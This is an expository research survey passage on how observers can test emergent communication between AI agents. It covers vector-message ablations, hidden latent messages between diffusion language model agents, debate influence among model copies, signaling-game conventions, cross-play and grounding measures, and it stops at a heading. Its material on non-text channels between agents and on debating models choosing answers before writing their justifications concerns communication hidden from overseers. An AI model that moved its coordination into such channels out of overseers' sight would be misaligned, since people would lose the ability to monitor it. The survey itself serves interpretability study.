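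On ordinary questions, by contrast, the wrong cache worked almost as well as the right one. With LatentMAS on the medical exam questions of MedQA, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with one from another question lowered it by only 0.4. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Qwen3-8B scored 93.7% with either the right or the wrong cache. The receiver could work out most of these answers alone, much as the agents in the matrix games could read the payoff tables. A usable message may still make no difference when the receiver already has what it needs.

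Zhang and Emu also split the effect of messages in LatentMAS into two parts by comparing no message with a message about another problem, and then that message with the right one. On GSM8K, the right messages lowered the accuracy of the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, by only 1.0 point compared with no messages. But messages about other problems lowered it by 6.2 points, and replacing them with the right messages raised it by 5.2. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, the same model gained 15 points from the right messages, and 8.3 of those points remained when the messages were about other problems.

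These samples were small, with 100 GSM8K problems and 60 from MATH-500. Cheng and colleagues found that the right content raised the same model's GSM8K score by just 1.5 points. Their settings differed, but their estimate is much more precise because they collected 2,500 answers per kind of message. Zhang and Emu add a useful control in which the receiver writes itself a message with the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B did about as well with its own message as with the sender's, so the benefit of relevant content didn't depend on having a second agent.

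### Steering the receiver

The most convincing evidence that an agent is listening is a change in its behavior that the observer predicted. If the observer predicts that replacing "zo" with "ku" will make B switch from left to right, and it does, then unfamiliar input is a poor explanation for the switch, because confusion alone wouldn't favor that particular change.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with models that write by repeatedly revising a whole answer. The sender passed four short vectors to the receiver. In one task, the answer depended on a chain of facts divided between the two agents. The receiver was right 8.6% of the time with no message, 72.9% with the right message, and 9.3% with a message from a different example. When the researchers changed one of the sender's facts, the receiver changed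 its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer that matched the new fact in 72.9%.

Gazzaev and colleagues then used QASC, a set of science questions that each depend on two facts, and gave one fact to each agent. Accuracy was 72.6% with no message, 80.8% with the right messages and 46.8% with the wrong ones. They report the 34-point gap between right and wrong messages as the effect of content. The gap is good evidence that the messages affected the receiver's answers, but it overstates how much they helped, because the right messages raised accuracy only 8.2 points above the score with no message. Wrong messages may have lowered accuracy partly because training rewarded the sender's encoder for preserving the answer label, so a wrong message could act as a recommendation to choose a particular wrong answer.

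The timing of messages also mattered. A single message just before the receiver answered raised QASC accuracy to 87.8%, compared with 80.8% for four rounds of exchange. But in a task where one agent had to ask for a code and the other had to look it up, a single late message achieved only 10.8%, compared with 100% for two-way exchange. An observer who tested only the late message in that task would have concluded that the channel was nearly useless.

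Replacing part of a message can show how much the receiver depends on it. *LatBridge* (2026) reports replacing between 0% and 100% of the rows in a vector message with rows from a similar problem. The replacements matched the originals in length and scale, so a drop in performance is less likely to come from unfamiliar input.

### Messages in a debate

Text messages between language models are easier to edit because the observer can remove one part and leave the rest. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) studied debates among three copies of the same model. Each agent answered a question, read the others' answers and reasoning, and then answered again. In the control condition, agents reconsidered the question the same number of times without seeing the others' messages. This control matters because models often change their answers just from thinking again.

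The researchers tested which answer agents that changed their minds would have chosen before writing any new reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, this early choice matched the final answer 65.4% of the time when the agent had read the others' messages, compared with 22.3% in the control. Many of these agents apparently chose their new answer as soon as they finished reading, then wrote the argument for it.

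Batra and colleagues also delivered messages with parts removed. For the same model, a peer's bare answer multiplied the odds of the receiver choosing that answer over its own by about 1.8, and the reasoning without the final answer line multiplied them by about 3.7. But the reasoning could still reveal the answer, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the argument from that of the conclusion. Labeling a peer's response as the receiver's own earlier opinion, without changing the text, roughly doubled the odds in its favor. Moving the response elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect.

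To silence a message, the researchers blocked the attention connections through which later parts of a model can access it. This removed all of the message's measured influence in two of the models but only 80% in Qwen3.5-9B, because most of that model's layers carry information forward through a mechanism the block didn't affect.

The messages changed the agents' behavior but didn't make them much more accurate. In two of the three models, debate improved accuracy by about one point over a majority vote on the first answers, and the gain in the third was too small to distinguish from zero. In all three, the agents all agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than in the control.

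## Testing whether successful agents interpret signals alike

A and B would score far above chance and pass any test of listening, even though A presses right when it receives "zo" and B presses left. To detect that difference, the observer has to compare how the two agents respond to the same signal.

### Half of the successful pairs had opposite codes

Kondylidis and colleagues made this comparison for simulated agents in the two-room game. In each run, the program paired actions with colors at random, and the agents had no access to the pairings. The agents started with no signals, and a sender that had no suitable signal for a color invented one. Each agent kept separate running totals of its signals' rewards in sending and in receiving, and dropped any signal it hadn't used in its last 20 rounds. A correct action earned a point and a wrong one lost a point, so an average reward of 0.80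 means success in 90% of rounds.

Each run had two phases of 10,000 rounds. The agents learned with their original partners in the first phase and were given new ones in the second. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs at the end of each phase.

| Agents in phase 1 | Reward | Intent met | Change in phase 2 | Reward | Intent met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.00 | 49% | A third agent joins | 0.80 | 70% |
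| Three, all of whom meet | 0.99 | 98% | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 | 99% |
| Three, two of whom never meet | 0.99 | 50% | Those two can now meet | 0.71 | 69% |

The 49% for two agents is an average of mostly very high and very low results, so it doesn't describe a typical pair. In about 40% of the runs, the receiver did what the sender would have done in at least nine rounds out of ten. In another 40%, it did so in at most one round out of ten. Kondylidis and colleagues describe these as two equilibria, and agents earn the full reward in both, whether they use the signals in the same way or in opposite ways.

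The split is even because the codes for the two directions, A to B and B to A, form independently. Each agent's habits as a sender have to fit the other's habits as a receiver, but nothing connects an agent's sending with its own receiving, because it keeps separate totals for them. Each direction settles on one of Lewis's two perfect codes, so the two directions match half the time.

### Why a third agent makes the difference

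Kondylidis and colleagues found the effect of a third agent by experiment. The following argument is not in their paper, but it explains their results and predicts which other groups would end up with a single code. It assumes that:

- there are as many signals as states, and each state has its own correct action
- each agent has one sending code and one receiving code, which it uses with every partner
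- any two agents that meet take turns at sending, and succeed every time.

A sender that always succeeds must use a different signal for each state, because a receiver can't give two different responses to the same signal. With as many signals as states, the sender then uses every signal exactly once. Let s(x) be the signal it sends in state x, R(x) the correct action in that state, and r the receiver's code. Perfect success means that r(s(x)) = R(x) for every state, which gives:

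r = R∘s⁻¹

The receiver must respond to each signal with the correct action for the state the sender uses that signal for. The sender's code therefore fixes the partner's entire receiving code. If a sender has two partners, its code fixes both of their receiving codes in the same way, so *any two agents that share a partner must respond to signals alike*.

When three agents all meet, each pair shares the third as a partner, so all three must have the same receiving code. In a population of two, the agents have no partner in common, so their receiving codes can differ. If two of three agents never meet, they still share the third as a partner and must have the same receiving code. The third agent shares a partner with neither of them, so its receiving code can be different.

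A larger group can be drawn as a network with a line between every two agents that meet. Agreement spreads in steps of two lines. If the network is connected and contains a loop with an odd number of agents, agreement reaches everyone, because a route with an odd number of lines can be made even by a detour to the loop, once around it, and back. If there is no odd loop, the agents divide into two groups, and each agent meets only members of the other group. Agreement then cannot spread from one group to the other, so each group can keep its own receiving code while everyone sends in the code that the other group responds to.

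Small errors weaken this only slightly. If two receivers each respond wrongly to a common sender 1% of the time, their responses to it can differ at most 2% of the time. Spare signals are a bigger problem. Three agents could all meet and succeed while each sends a pair of signals that no other agent sends, so no agent would ever receive the signals it sends. An agent that recognizes its partners could also keep a separate code for each, and no pattern of meetings would force it to settle on a single code.

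### Which groups have to agree

Kondylidis and colleagues state that shared interpretations require at least three agents, each able to interact with every other. For exactly three agents, this matches the argument above, because the only connected network of three with an odd loop is the one where all of them meet. For more than three, requiring every pair to interact is stricter than necessary. Five agents in a ring, each meeting only its two neighbors, would also have to share interpretations if they always succeeded.

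Their practical advice is less strict than their second condition. For larger populations, they suggest a "misunderstanding detection" team of three agents that all interact successfully with each other. They say any agent that then succeeds with one of the three can be assumed to share the team's interpretations. This works because the three form an odd loop, even if the other agents never meet.

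Adding more agents is not enough to prevent successful misunderstandings. When the researchers split four agents into two pairs and let them interact only with agents from the other pair, about half of the runs ended in successful misunderstandings. The argument also suggests a remedy that needs no third agent, which is to make an agent sometimes answer its own signals. That agent then forms a loop of one, which is odd. If A succeeds with itself and with B, then A and B must respond to A's signals in the same way.

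The same difference between two agents and three appeared in an earlier experiment with neural networks. In *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019) gave two agents half of an image each. The agents exchanged messages, and both then had to pick the right caption from ten. Two agents trained together did well with each other, but when each was paired with a copy of itself, success fell to 10%, which Graesser and colleagues call random chance. Two independent guessers would both be right only 1% of the time, but copies of one network may well make the same guess. In communities of three to ten agents, where every pair interacted, the agents did as well with copies of themselves as with each other.

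Graesser and colleagues also have evidence that agents don't all need to meet to communicate successfully. They trained two communities separately, then let some members of each interact with members of the other. After 200,000 more plays, agents from different communities who had never met succeeded 65.6% of the time when contact between the communities was frequent, and 52.4% when it was rarer. Both rates are well short of full agreement, but much better than 10%.

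### Agreement has a chance level too

A measure of agreement needs a baseline, just as a success rate does. Two agents with unrelated codes for two signals will agree about both signals half the time and about neither otherwise. With M signals and M states, there are M! one-to-one codes. If two agents' codes are independent and all codes are equally likely, the agents will give the same response to any given signal with probability 1/M. With three signals, one pair of agents in six would agree about all of them, half would agree about exactly one, and a third would agree about none.

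The baseline also depends on who meets whom. Besides the intent-met rate, Kondylidis and colleagues report a semantic alignment score for the whole population. For three agents of whom two never met, it was 0.68, which sounds like considerable agreement. But the two agents that share the go-between have to agree, and each of them agrees with the go-between half the time by luck. If the score averages over the three pairs, its chance level is:

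(1 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 2/3

Kondylidis and colleagues also describe 68% as equal to chance for three agents. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, 68% would be 0.04.

The same calculation for two groups of two gives 2/3 again, because two of the six pairs have to agree and the other four agree half the time. The measured score was 0.64. Agents in the same group scored 0.86 rather than the predicted 1, and Kondylidis and colleagues don't explain why. Disagreements about surplus signals could be the reason, since agents in the three-agent version still had 2.48 signals on average when they needed only two.

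### Are two one-way conventions a misunderstanding?

An observer could describe a pair with opposite codes as having one convention for each direction, and there can be good reasons to want that. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays*, a 2026 paper on language-model agents that work for different organizations, defines a protocol as a pair of representations, one for each direction, with an identical format in both as a special case. The paper measures a message in the receiver's units because different systems divide the same text differently. The best format from A to B may therefore not be the best from B to A. The selfish-game agents of Vogt and Coumans likewise understood each other's words without adopting them.

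Opposite codes lead to mistakes when an agent relies on its own responses to work out what its partner did, as in the four rounds between A and B. An observer could check for this by having A predict B's press. If A would press right on "zo" but predicts that B will press left, it has learned both conventions. If it predicts that B will also press right, it has misunderstood B. The agents in the experiment make no such predictions, so the results show that their codes differ, but not that either agent has a false belief about the other.

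False beliefs about agreement are easier to identify in people than in artificial agents. In *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, Li, Gatt and Poesio studied recorded conversations from the HCRC MapTask corpus, in which partners may believe they agree while referring to different things. They recorded the speaker's and the addressee's interpretations separately for each of about 13,000 referring expressions. A language model did the annotating, so the records are the model's interpretations of what each person meant.

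### Did the codes or the learning rule cause the failures?

The agents' reward dropped with new partners and did not recover, possibly because their learning rule made old habits almost impossible to change. The drop may therefore be weaker evidence that opposite codes are harmful than it appears.

In the three-agent case, two of the agents had never met. In about half of the runs, the go-between's receiving code was the opposite of the one the other two used. Those two had learned to send in the go-between's code, so when they finally met, each responded wrongly to every signal. If all three pairs meet equally often, a third of the rounds in these runs fail and the average reward is 0.33. Runs with a single code earn 1.00, so the average across all runs would be about 0.67 if no agent changed its habits. The measured reward was 0.69 after 100 rounds and 0.71 after 10,000. For four agents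 in two groups, the same calculation also gives 0.67, and the measured reward was 0.68. The measured rewards are close to those calculated for agents that never change their habits, so the agents evidently learned very little from thousands of failures.

Their running totals explain this. After 10,000 rounds between two agents, each has received each signal about 2,500 times, nearly always with success, so the total for the usual response is over 2,000. When a third agent joins, each of the original two will receive a given signal from the newcomer only about 800 times during the next 10,000 rounds. Even if all those rounds failed, the total for the usual response would stay far above the total for the other response, and successes with the old partner would keep adding to it.

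If a newcomer joins a pair with opposite codes and neither of them changes, the newcomer can't interpret both correctly, because it hears "zo" for red from one and for green from the other. When it sends "zo" or "ku", only one of them will respond correctly, but it can solve this by inventing new signals that both learn. Four of the six combinations of sender and receiver would work without new signals, and five would work with them. Averaged with the runs that began with a single code, this predicts a reward between 0.67 and 0.83. The measured reward of 0.80 falls in that range, and the average vocabulary grew from about two signals to 2.75.

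So the initial failures come from the codes, but they persist largely because of the learning rule. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because pairs with a shared code accepted a newcomer under the same rule. But agents that gave more weight to recent rounds might repair a mismatch. Kondylidis and colleagues write that such populations are unable to adapt to new partners, but this is well supported only for agents that learn in this way. They found that the same two conditions held when they repeated the experiments with unequal rewards and with three states and three actions, but those changes don't test a different learning rule.

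### Tests for an observer

The expected scores below are for pairs that always succeed with two equally common colors and two signals. The first column of scores is for a pair that uses the same code in both directions, and the second is for a pair like A and B.

| Test | Same code | Opposite codes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play with the original partner | 100% | 100% |
| Swap roles and count the signals to which both respond alike | 100% | 0% |
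| Let each agent answer its own signals | 100% | 0% |
| Add a newcomer that learns to receive from both, without knowing who is sending | 100% | 50% |
| Pair the agents with agents from other runs and average the results | 50% | 50% |

Swapping roles is the most direct test, but it requires agents that have learned to do both jobs. If one agent has always been the sender, its response to a signal is untrained and doesn't show what it meant when it sent that signal. The observer also has to check that the signals each agent sends match the other's responses. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) measures "protocol symmetry", how similar the agents' messages are when they observe the same thing. Similar messages help a group only if its members also respond to them correctly. In the failing runs with a go-between, the two agents that had never met sent the same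 signals for the same colors and responded to signals alike, yet they failed in every round together.

To let an agent answer its own signals, the observer needs a second copy of it that hasn't seen the light. If the copy scores high and the agent also succeeds with its partner, both agents respond to those signals in the same way. A low score is harder to interpret because the agent may never have heard its own signals before, in which case the copy should do about as well as a guesser. The 0% for opposite codes is more informative, since guessing would succeed half the time.

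The newcomer test works best if the observer stops the original agents from learning. Their habits then stay fixed, and the newcomer's score depends only on whether those agents use the signals consistently. Testing newcomers with pairs known to share a code controls for how fast a newcomer can learn.

Saved copies of agents can also show whether a language has changed over time. After two communities came into contact, Graesser and colleagues paired agents that used the resulting language with saved agents that still used the old ones. When one community was much larger, its saved agents could communicate almost perfectly with speakers of the new language, while the smaller community's saved agents performed near chance. Testing only current members of the two communities would have shown high success, but not that the smaller community's language had disappeared.

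Cross-play, in which agents trained separately play together without further training, can't distinguish the two kinds of pair in this game. Two pairs may each have a perfectly shared code and still fail when they swap partners, because one pair uses "zo" for red and the other uses it for green. A poor cross-play score means that a pair's convention was arbitrary and a stranger would have to learn it. The original partners may still have understood each other.

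### Playing with strangers

In current usage, self-play is the score agents get with the partners or copies they trained with. (Graesser and colleagues instead used "self-play" for an agent playing with itself and "cross-play" for two trained partners playing together.) The gap between self-play and cross-play is a standard measure of how much agents depend on conventions that a stranger wouldn't know.

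*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) starts from the size of that gap. In its example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers, and they get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the 1-point levers and get the full point. But agents trained separately may settle on different ones, and would match only one time in nine on average. Strangers do much better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

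Other-Play leads agents to this choice by randomly relabeling the game for each agent in every training round, without changing the rules. An agent can't learn to rely on "the third lever" if its partner's third lever is a different one each time. Hu and colleagues applied the method to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about color or rank. A perfect score is 25. They relabeled the colors, which are interchangeable under the rules. For each training method, they trained 12 agents with four network designs and paired them with each other.

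| Training method | With own partner | With strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an added prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods are indistinguishable when agents play only with their own partners, but the first does very badly when they play with strangers. In one example, an agent used a color hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took it as an instruction to play the second. The prediction task, which trained agents to judge whether a card was playable, helped more than Other-Play alone. Other-Play also didn't rule out all secret conventions. One agent learned to use a hint of any color as an instruction to play the fifth card, which relabeling colors can't prevent.

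Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board game club play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent, which came from earlier work, had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. Its results with similarly trained agents were evidently a poor guide to how well it would do with people.

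Later work has tried to improve Other-Play and to make the tests harder. Other-Play originally required someone to list the game's interchangeable parts in advance. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) let a program search for relabelings that turn one successful strategy into another, even if the relabelings change some of the rules. They report better results with strangers than when they used only exact symmetries.

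Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, asked whether agents trained with the same code count as strangers. They wrote 22 versions of an Other-Play program for the game Yokai, trained each version eight times, and kept the 11 versions that played well enough with their own partners. Agents scored an average of 4.89 with strangers from the same version and 4.85 with strangers from a different one, so using a different version made no detectable difference. The study covers one game and one training method. A harder test, which *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) calls held-out cross-play, pairs agents with partners trained by different methods.

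### Learning a stranger's code

Other-Play alone wouldn't help A and B. "Zo" and "ku" are as interchangeable as the 1-point levers, but A and B have no equivalent of the 0.9 lever to choose instead. If the signals were relabeled at random every round, the receiver would learn nothing from a single signal. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a similar case, where two agents have to pick the same card and Other-Play gives them no basis for coordinating. It solves this by letting each agent see what the other is attending to.

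Another solution is to give the agents time to establish a code after they meet. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) uses a game with a teacher and a student. Both see three objects (binary numbers) one after another, and the teacher sends one of five symbols with each. Then only the teacher sees one of the objects again, and sends a symbol from which the student has to identify it. Random guessing would succeed one time in three.

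Agents trained in the ordinary way succeeded every time with themselves but only 39% of the time with strangers. They had learned a fixed code during training and ignored the demonstration at the start of each game. To prevent this, Cope and Schoots shuffled the five symbols at random for each training game, which raised success with strangers to 96%. Replacing individual symbols at random, with a probability of 30%, raised it to 98%. Replacing every symbol raised it only to 49%, because the teacher then never learned to give each object its own symbol.

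To check what the students had learned, the researchers replaced the teacher with a program that made up a new code for each game. On a scale from 0 to 1, students from ordinary training scored 0 for following the new code, and those trained with shuffled symbols scored 1. The researchers tested the teachers by randomly changing the symbols in the demonstration. Teachers trained with random replacements scored 0.85 for adapting their final symbol to match. Those trained with shuffled symbols scored 0, because they could succeed in training by always using the same code and leaving the student to work it out.

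Agents can therefore have high success with strangers either because they already share a code or because they can learn a new one quickly. An observer can tell which is true by removing the demonstration, since only agents that already share a code would still succeed. A and B have no such demonstration, because they never see the same light.

*Drawing with Strangers* (2026) applies cross-play to agents that communicate with sketches. It tests whether independently learned signal meanings align across populations, not only whether the agents act together successfully, and finds that larger populations help strangers understand each other. This result doesn't follow from the argument about odd loops, which applies only to agents connected by a chain of meetings. Two separate populations could each agree internally on what "zo" means and still use it for opposite colors. Sketches may be different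 because a drawing can resemble its subject, so a stranger can use the resemblance as well as convention to interpret it.

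## Working out what the signals are about

An observer can be wrong about what signals stand for even when two agents respond to every signal in the same way. Suppose a pair communicates about photographs, and the sender sends "zo" whenever the target is a beaver. The observer may translate "zo" as "beaver" when the agents are actually responding to patches of brown and would use "zo" just as readily for a loaf of bread.

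### Agents that could communicate about noise

*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) gives the classic demonstration. A sender and a receiver saw the same two photographs, which always came from different categories, such as beaver and bayonet. The sender knew which one was the target and sent one of 100 symbols. The receiver saw the photographs in random order and had to pick the target. In a second version, the agents saw different photographs of the same two categories, so the sender might see one beaver and the receiver another. This should have encouraged them to communicate about categories, because they no longer had any image in common.

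Each agent turned every photograph into a vector, a list of numbers. The researchers calculated how similar an agent's vectors were for each pair of photographs, then correlated these similarities with the other agent's. They also correlated each agent's similarities with those of the input vectors, which came from a network trained to recognize object categories.

| Correlation in successful runs | Same photographs | Different photographs |
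|---|---|---|
| Sender and receiver | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Sender and input | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Receiver and input | 0.33 | 0.37 |

So the agents agreed almost perfectly about which photographs were alike, but their agreement had little to do with the objects. Photographs from the same category even became less alike. They should have become more alike if the agents, who never had to tell one beaver from another, had come to treat all beavers as the same. The similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender's vectors, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

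Bouchacourt and Baroni then gave the trained agents pairs of random noise vectors instead of photographs. Agents trained on the same photographs succeeded 95% of the time and those trained on different photographs 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers made the other noise vector the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time. The symbols therefore seem to describe how the target differs from the other image, as "the darker one" would, although the researchers couldn't identify the property involved.

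The noise test shows that the code could work without objects, but the symbols may still have contained information about objects when the agents saw photographs. For example, someone who tells basketballs from tennis balls by size could use the same two words for a large and a small gray disc.

### Preventing the shortcut

Later experiments made it harder for agents to rely on such details. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, trained agents on 1.3 million photographs, with 2,048 symbols and 128 candidates per round. Both agents saw the same picture of the target in some runs, while in others the program cropped, recolored and blurred it differently for each agent.

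| Target pictures in training | Vision network | Success with new photographs | Success with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Separate | 91.2% | 43.4% |
| Identical | Shared | 92.8% | 84.7% |
| Altered | Separate | 81.5% | 0.8% |
| Altered | Shared | 82.2% | 0.8% |

Chance is 0.8%, so the agents trained on altered pictures could not communicate about noise. They also did worse with photographs, so an observer who chose the pair with the highest score would have chosen one that relied on low-level details. The agents with separate networks and identical pictures are an intermediate case. They did far better than chance with noise, but their symbols were also related to object categories.

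*Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games* (2019) found that randomly rotating the sender's images tended to make messages capture more of what the images showed. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) reported a similar benefit from combining altered images with additional tasks. But in 2024, *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* again found that agents drifted away from the input as they became more aligned with each other.

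*Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical reason why this can happen. Suppose there are four equally common pictures (a cat, a dog, a car and a truck) and two signals. The receiver chooses between the target and a picture drawn at random from the four. If "zo" covers the two animals and "ku" the two vehicles, the receiver succeeds 75% of the time, for the same reason as in the earlier example with a thousand pictures. It succeeds just as often if "zo" covers the cat and the truck, and "ku" the dog and the car.

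Ben Zion and colleagues prove that the best possible result in such a game depends only on how often the sender uses each message. Any code that uses all messages equally often can be optimal, however arbitrarily it groups the targets. The grouping does matter if the receiver has to reconstruct the target and loses more the further off its answer is. Suppose the targets are balls with diameters of 1, 2, 11 and 12 cm. If the code uses one message for the two small balls and another for the two large ones, the receiver can answer 1.5 or 11.5 and miss by half a centimeter. If the code groups 1 with 12 and 2 with 11, the best answer is always 6.5, which misses by 4.5 or 5.5.

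The proof shows that an arbitrary code can be optimal, but training may not produce one. In an experiment with pictures of colored shapes, the pictures that shared a message varied 18% less than if they had been assigned to messages at random. For agents trained to reconstruct the target, the pictures that shared a message varied 48% less. Both codes therefore reflected the pictures to some extent.

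### Comparing signals with a list of categories

The simplest way to assign meanings is to count how often each signal occurs with each category on a list. Dessì and colleagues summarized such counts with mutual information, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The agents trained on altered pictures with separate vision networks scored 0.58. For those trained on identical pictures with a shared network, the relationship between signals and categories was no stronger than chance.

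Ben Zion and colleagues measured message purity, the share of images that belong to the most common category for their message. A sender that gave every image its own message would have a purity of 100% without having any categories, so they compared the purity they measured with that of a random assignment with the same number of images per message. Researchers can also train a program to guess the category from the signals. In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026), such a program identified an agent's situation 58% of the time, compared with 25% by chance and 100% for a code designed by people.

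A mediocre score is hard to interpret, because the agents may be using their signals inconsistently, or using them consistently for categories that aren't on the list. When Dessì and colleagues looked at the images for their sender's most frequent symbols, one symbol went with birds on branches, another with dogs indoors and a third with things that glow in the dark. The symbol for birds on branches would look inconsistent if scored against a list of species, since it covers many species and leaves out the same birds in flight.

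Programs can now do much of the matching. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) presents an algorithm that matches parts of messages with meanings, and *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) presents one that extracts rules for what messages mean. The results still depend on how the observer described the scenes.

### Topographic similarity

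An observer can ask whether similar things get similar signals, instead of asking what each signal means. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) describes a measure of this called topographic similarity, which Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby defined in 2006. It is the correlation, across pairs of meanings, between how far apart the meanings are and how far apart their signals are.

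Suppose there are four objects and a signal consists of two letters. Two possible codes are:

| Object | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | aa | aa |
| Red square | ab | bb |
| Green circle | ba | ba |
| Green square | bb | ab |

The distance between two objects is the number of properties (color and shape) in which they differ. The distance between two signals is the number of letters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one signal into the other.

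| Pair | Objects | Signals, first code | Signals, second code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, green circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, green square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, green circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, green square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green circle, green square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The topographic similarity is 1 for the first code, where the distances match exactly, and −0.5 for the second. A receiver that has learned either code will succeed every time.

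Four objects are too few for a useful test. There are 24 ways to assign the four signals, and eight of them score 1, while the other 16 score −0.5. A random code therefore has a one-in-three chance of a perfect score.

The result also depends on which properties the observer counts. Suppose the red circle and the green square are on the left of the screen, and the other two objects are on the right. The first letter of the second code then gives the position ("a" for left), and the second letter gives the shape ("a" for circle). If the observer measures distance by position and shape instead of color and shape, the second code scores 1. A low score can therefore mean the observer has chosen the wrong properties.

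With the colored shapes, Ben Zion and colleagues measured a topographic similarity of 0.09 for agents trained to pick the target and 0.34 for those trained to reconstruct it. But the first group picked the target from 41 candidates 62% of the time, compared with 32% for the second. With handwritten digits, the two groups had nearly the same topographic similarity. *Emergent Communication* (2022) found that in games with photographs, better performance on new images didn't go with higher topographic similarity, and concluded that the measure doesn't seem to capture the structure of languages about images.

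### Translating signals into English

*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) tried to translate whole messages into English without any examples of correct translations. The study used MSCOCO, a collection of about 117,000 photographs with five English captions each. The agents saw only the photographs. The sender described a target photograph with six symbols from a set of 64, and the receiver picked it from ten candidates. The researchers used four versions of the game, which differed in how they chose the other nine candidates.

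They then gave a translation system two separate collections of text, the agents' messages and the English captions, without telling it which belonged together. Training had three steps:

1. The system learned English from a large body of text.
2. It continued training on the agents' messages, so that it represented both languages in the same way internally.
3. It translated text into the other language and back, and learned to recover the original. It also learned to repair sentences that the program had deliberately damaged.

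The researchers compared each translation with the five captions of the photograph the sender had seen and kept the highest BLEU score. BLEU measures, on a scale up to 100, how many short word sequences two texts share. The CLIP score is a model's estimate of how well a text fits an image.

| Source of the messages | Success in the game | BLEU | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other candidates chosen at random | 80.2% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
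| Each from a different category | 78.4% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| From the same broad group, such as animals | 77.4% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| From the same category, such as giraffes | 70.5% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Agents without training | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.151 |

Real captions had a CLIP score of 0.29, so the best translations closed a little under a third of the gap between the scores of untrained agents and human captions. For comparison, the same method scored 5.65 BLEU on Chinese captions, though it had much less text to learn from. The translations of the agents' messages often captured the main subject of a photograph but added details that weren't there, such as a computer mouse. Levy and colleagues suggest that the system added these to bring its sentences up to the usual length of a caption.

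These scores are good evidence that the messages contain information about what is in the photographs, but they don't establish that the messages name those things. When all ten candidates show giraffes, the word "giraffe" doesn't help to pick one, and the researchers suspect that the agents used features such as the camera angle, the background and the size of the object. Yet messages from this game had the second-highest BLEU score. Dry grass in the background makes a giraffe more likely, so a system trained on captions could write "giraffe" in response to a message about the grass.

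Untrained agents are also an easy baseline to beat. Captions often resemble each other, so a fluent caption for the wrong photograph would earn some points. Scoring the translations against the captions of other photographs would show how many points can be earned this way.

Levy and colleagues propose, as future work, translating messages into English and back, then testing how well the receiver can use them. This would show whether the English preserves the distinctions the receiver needs, but a dictionary that swapped "red" and "green" would still pass. To catch that error, the observer could write a new description in English, translate it into the agents' language and see which picture the receiver picks.

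### Red or left

Suppose every training scene contains one red object and one green object, and the red one is always on the left. The sender sends "zo" when the target is red and "ku" when it is green, and the receiver always picks the target. "Zo" could mean "red" or "left", and more scenes of this kind would not show which.

The scene that separates them has the green object on the left and the red one on the right. The red object is the target.

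| Sender's rule | Receiver's rule | Signal | Receiver picks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | Color | zo | Red, on the right | Yes |
| Position | Position | ku | Red, on the right | Yes |
| Color | Position | zo | Green, on the left | No |
| Position | Color | ku | Green, on the left | No |

The agents succeed in the new scene if both follow color or both follow position, so success shows only that their rules match. To find out what "zo" is about, the observer has to look at which signal the sender chose. If the agents fail, one follows color and the other position, and they picked the same object for different reasons throughout training.

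The agents have never seen an arrangement like the one in the new scene, so they may respond in a way that fits neither rule. "Zo" could also mean "the red thing on the left", which describes nothing in the new scene. The observer could add scenes with two red objects, or with one object in the middle.

Varying the properties independently from the start is better. *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (Ohmer, Marino and colleagues, 2021) did this with objects defined by color, size and shape. Wall color, floor color and the object's orientation varied independently. The sender and receiver could see different images of the same object, so a sender that described a yellow wall would often mislead a receiver that saw a green one.

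### Quine's rabbit

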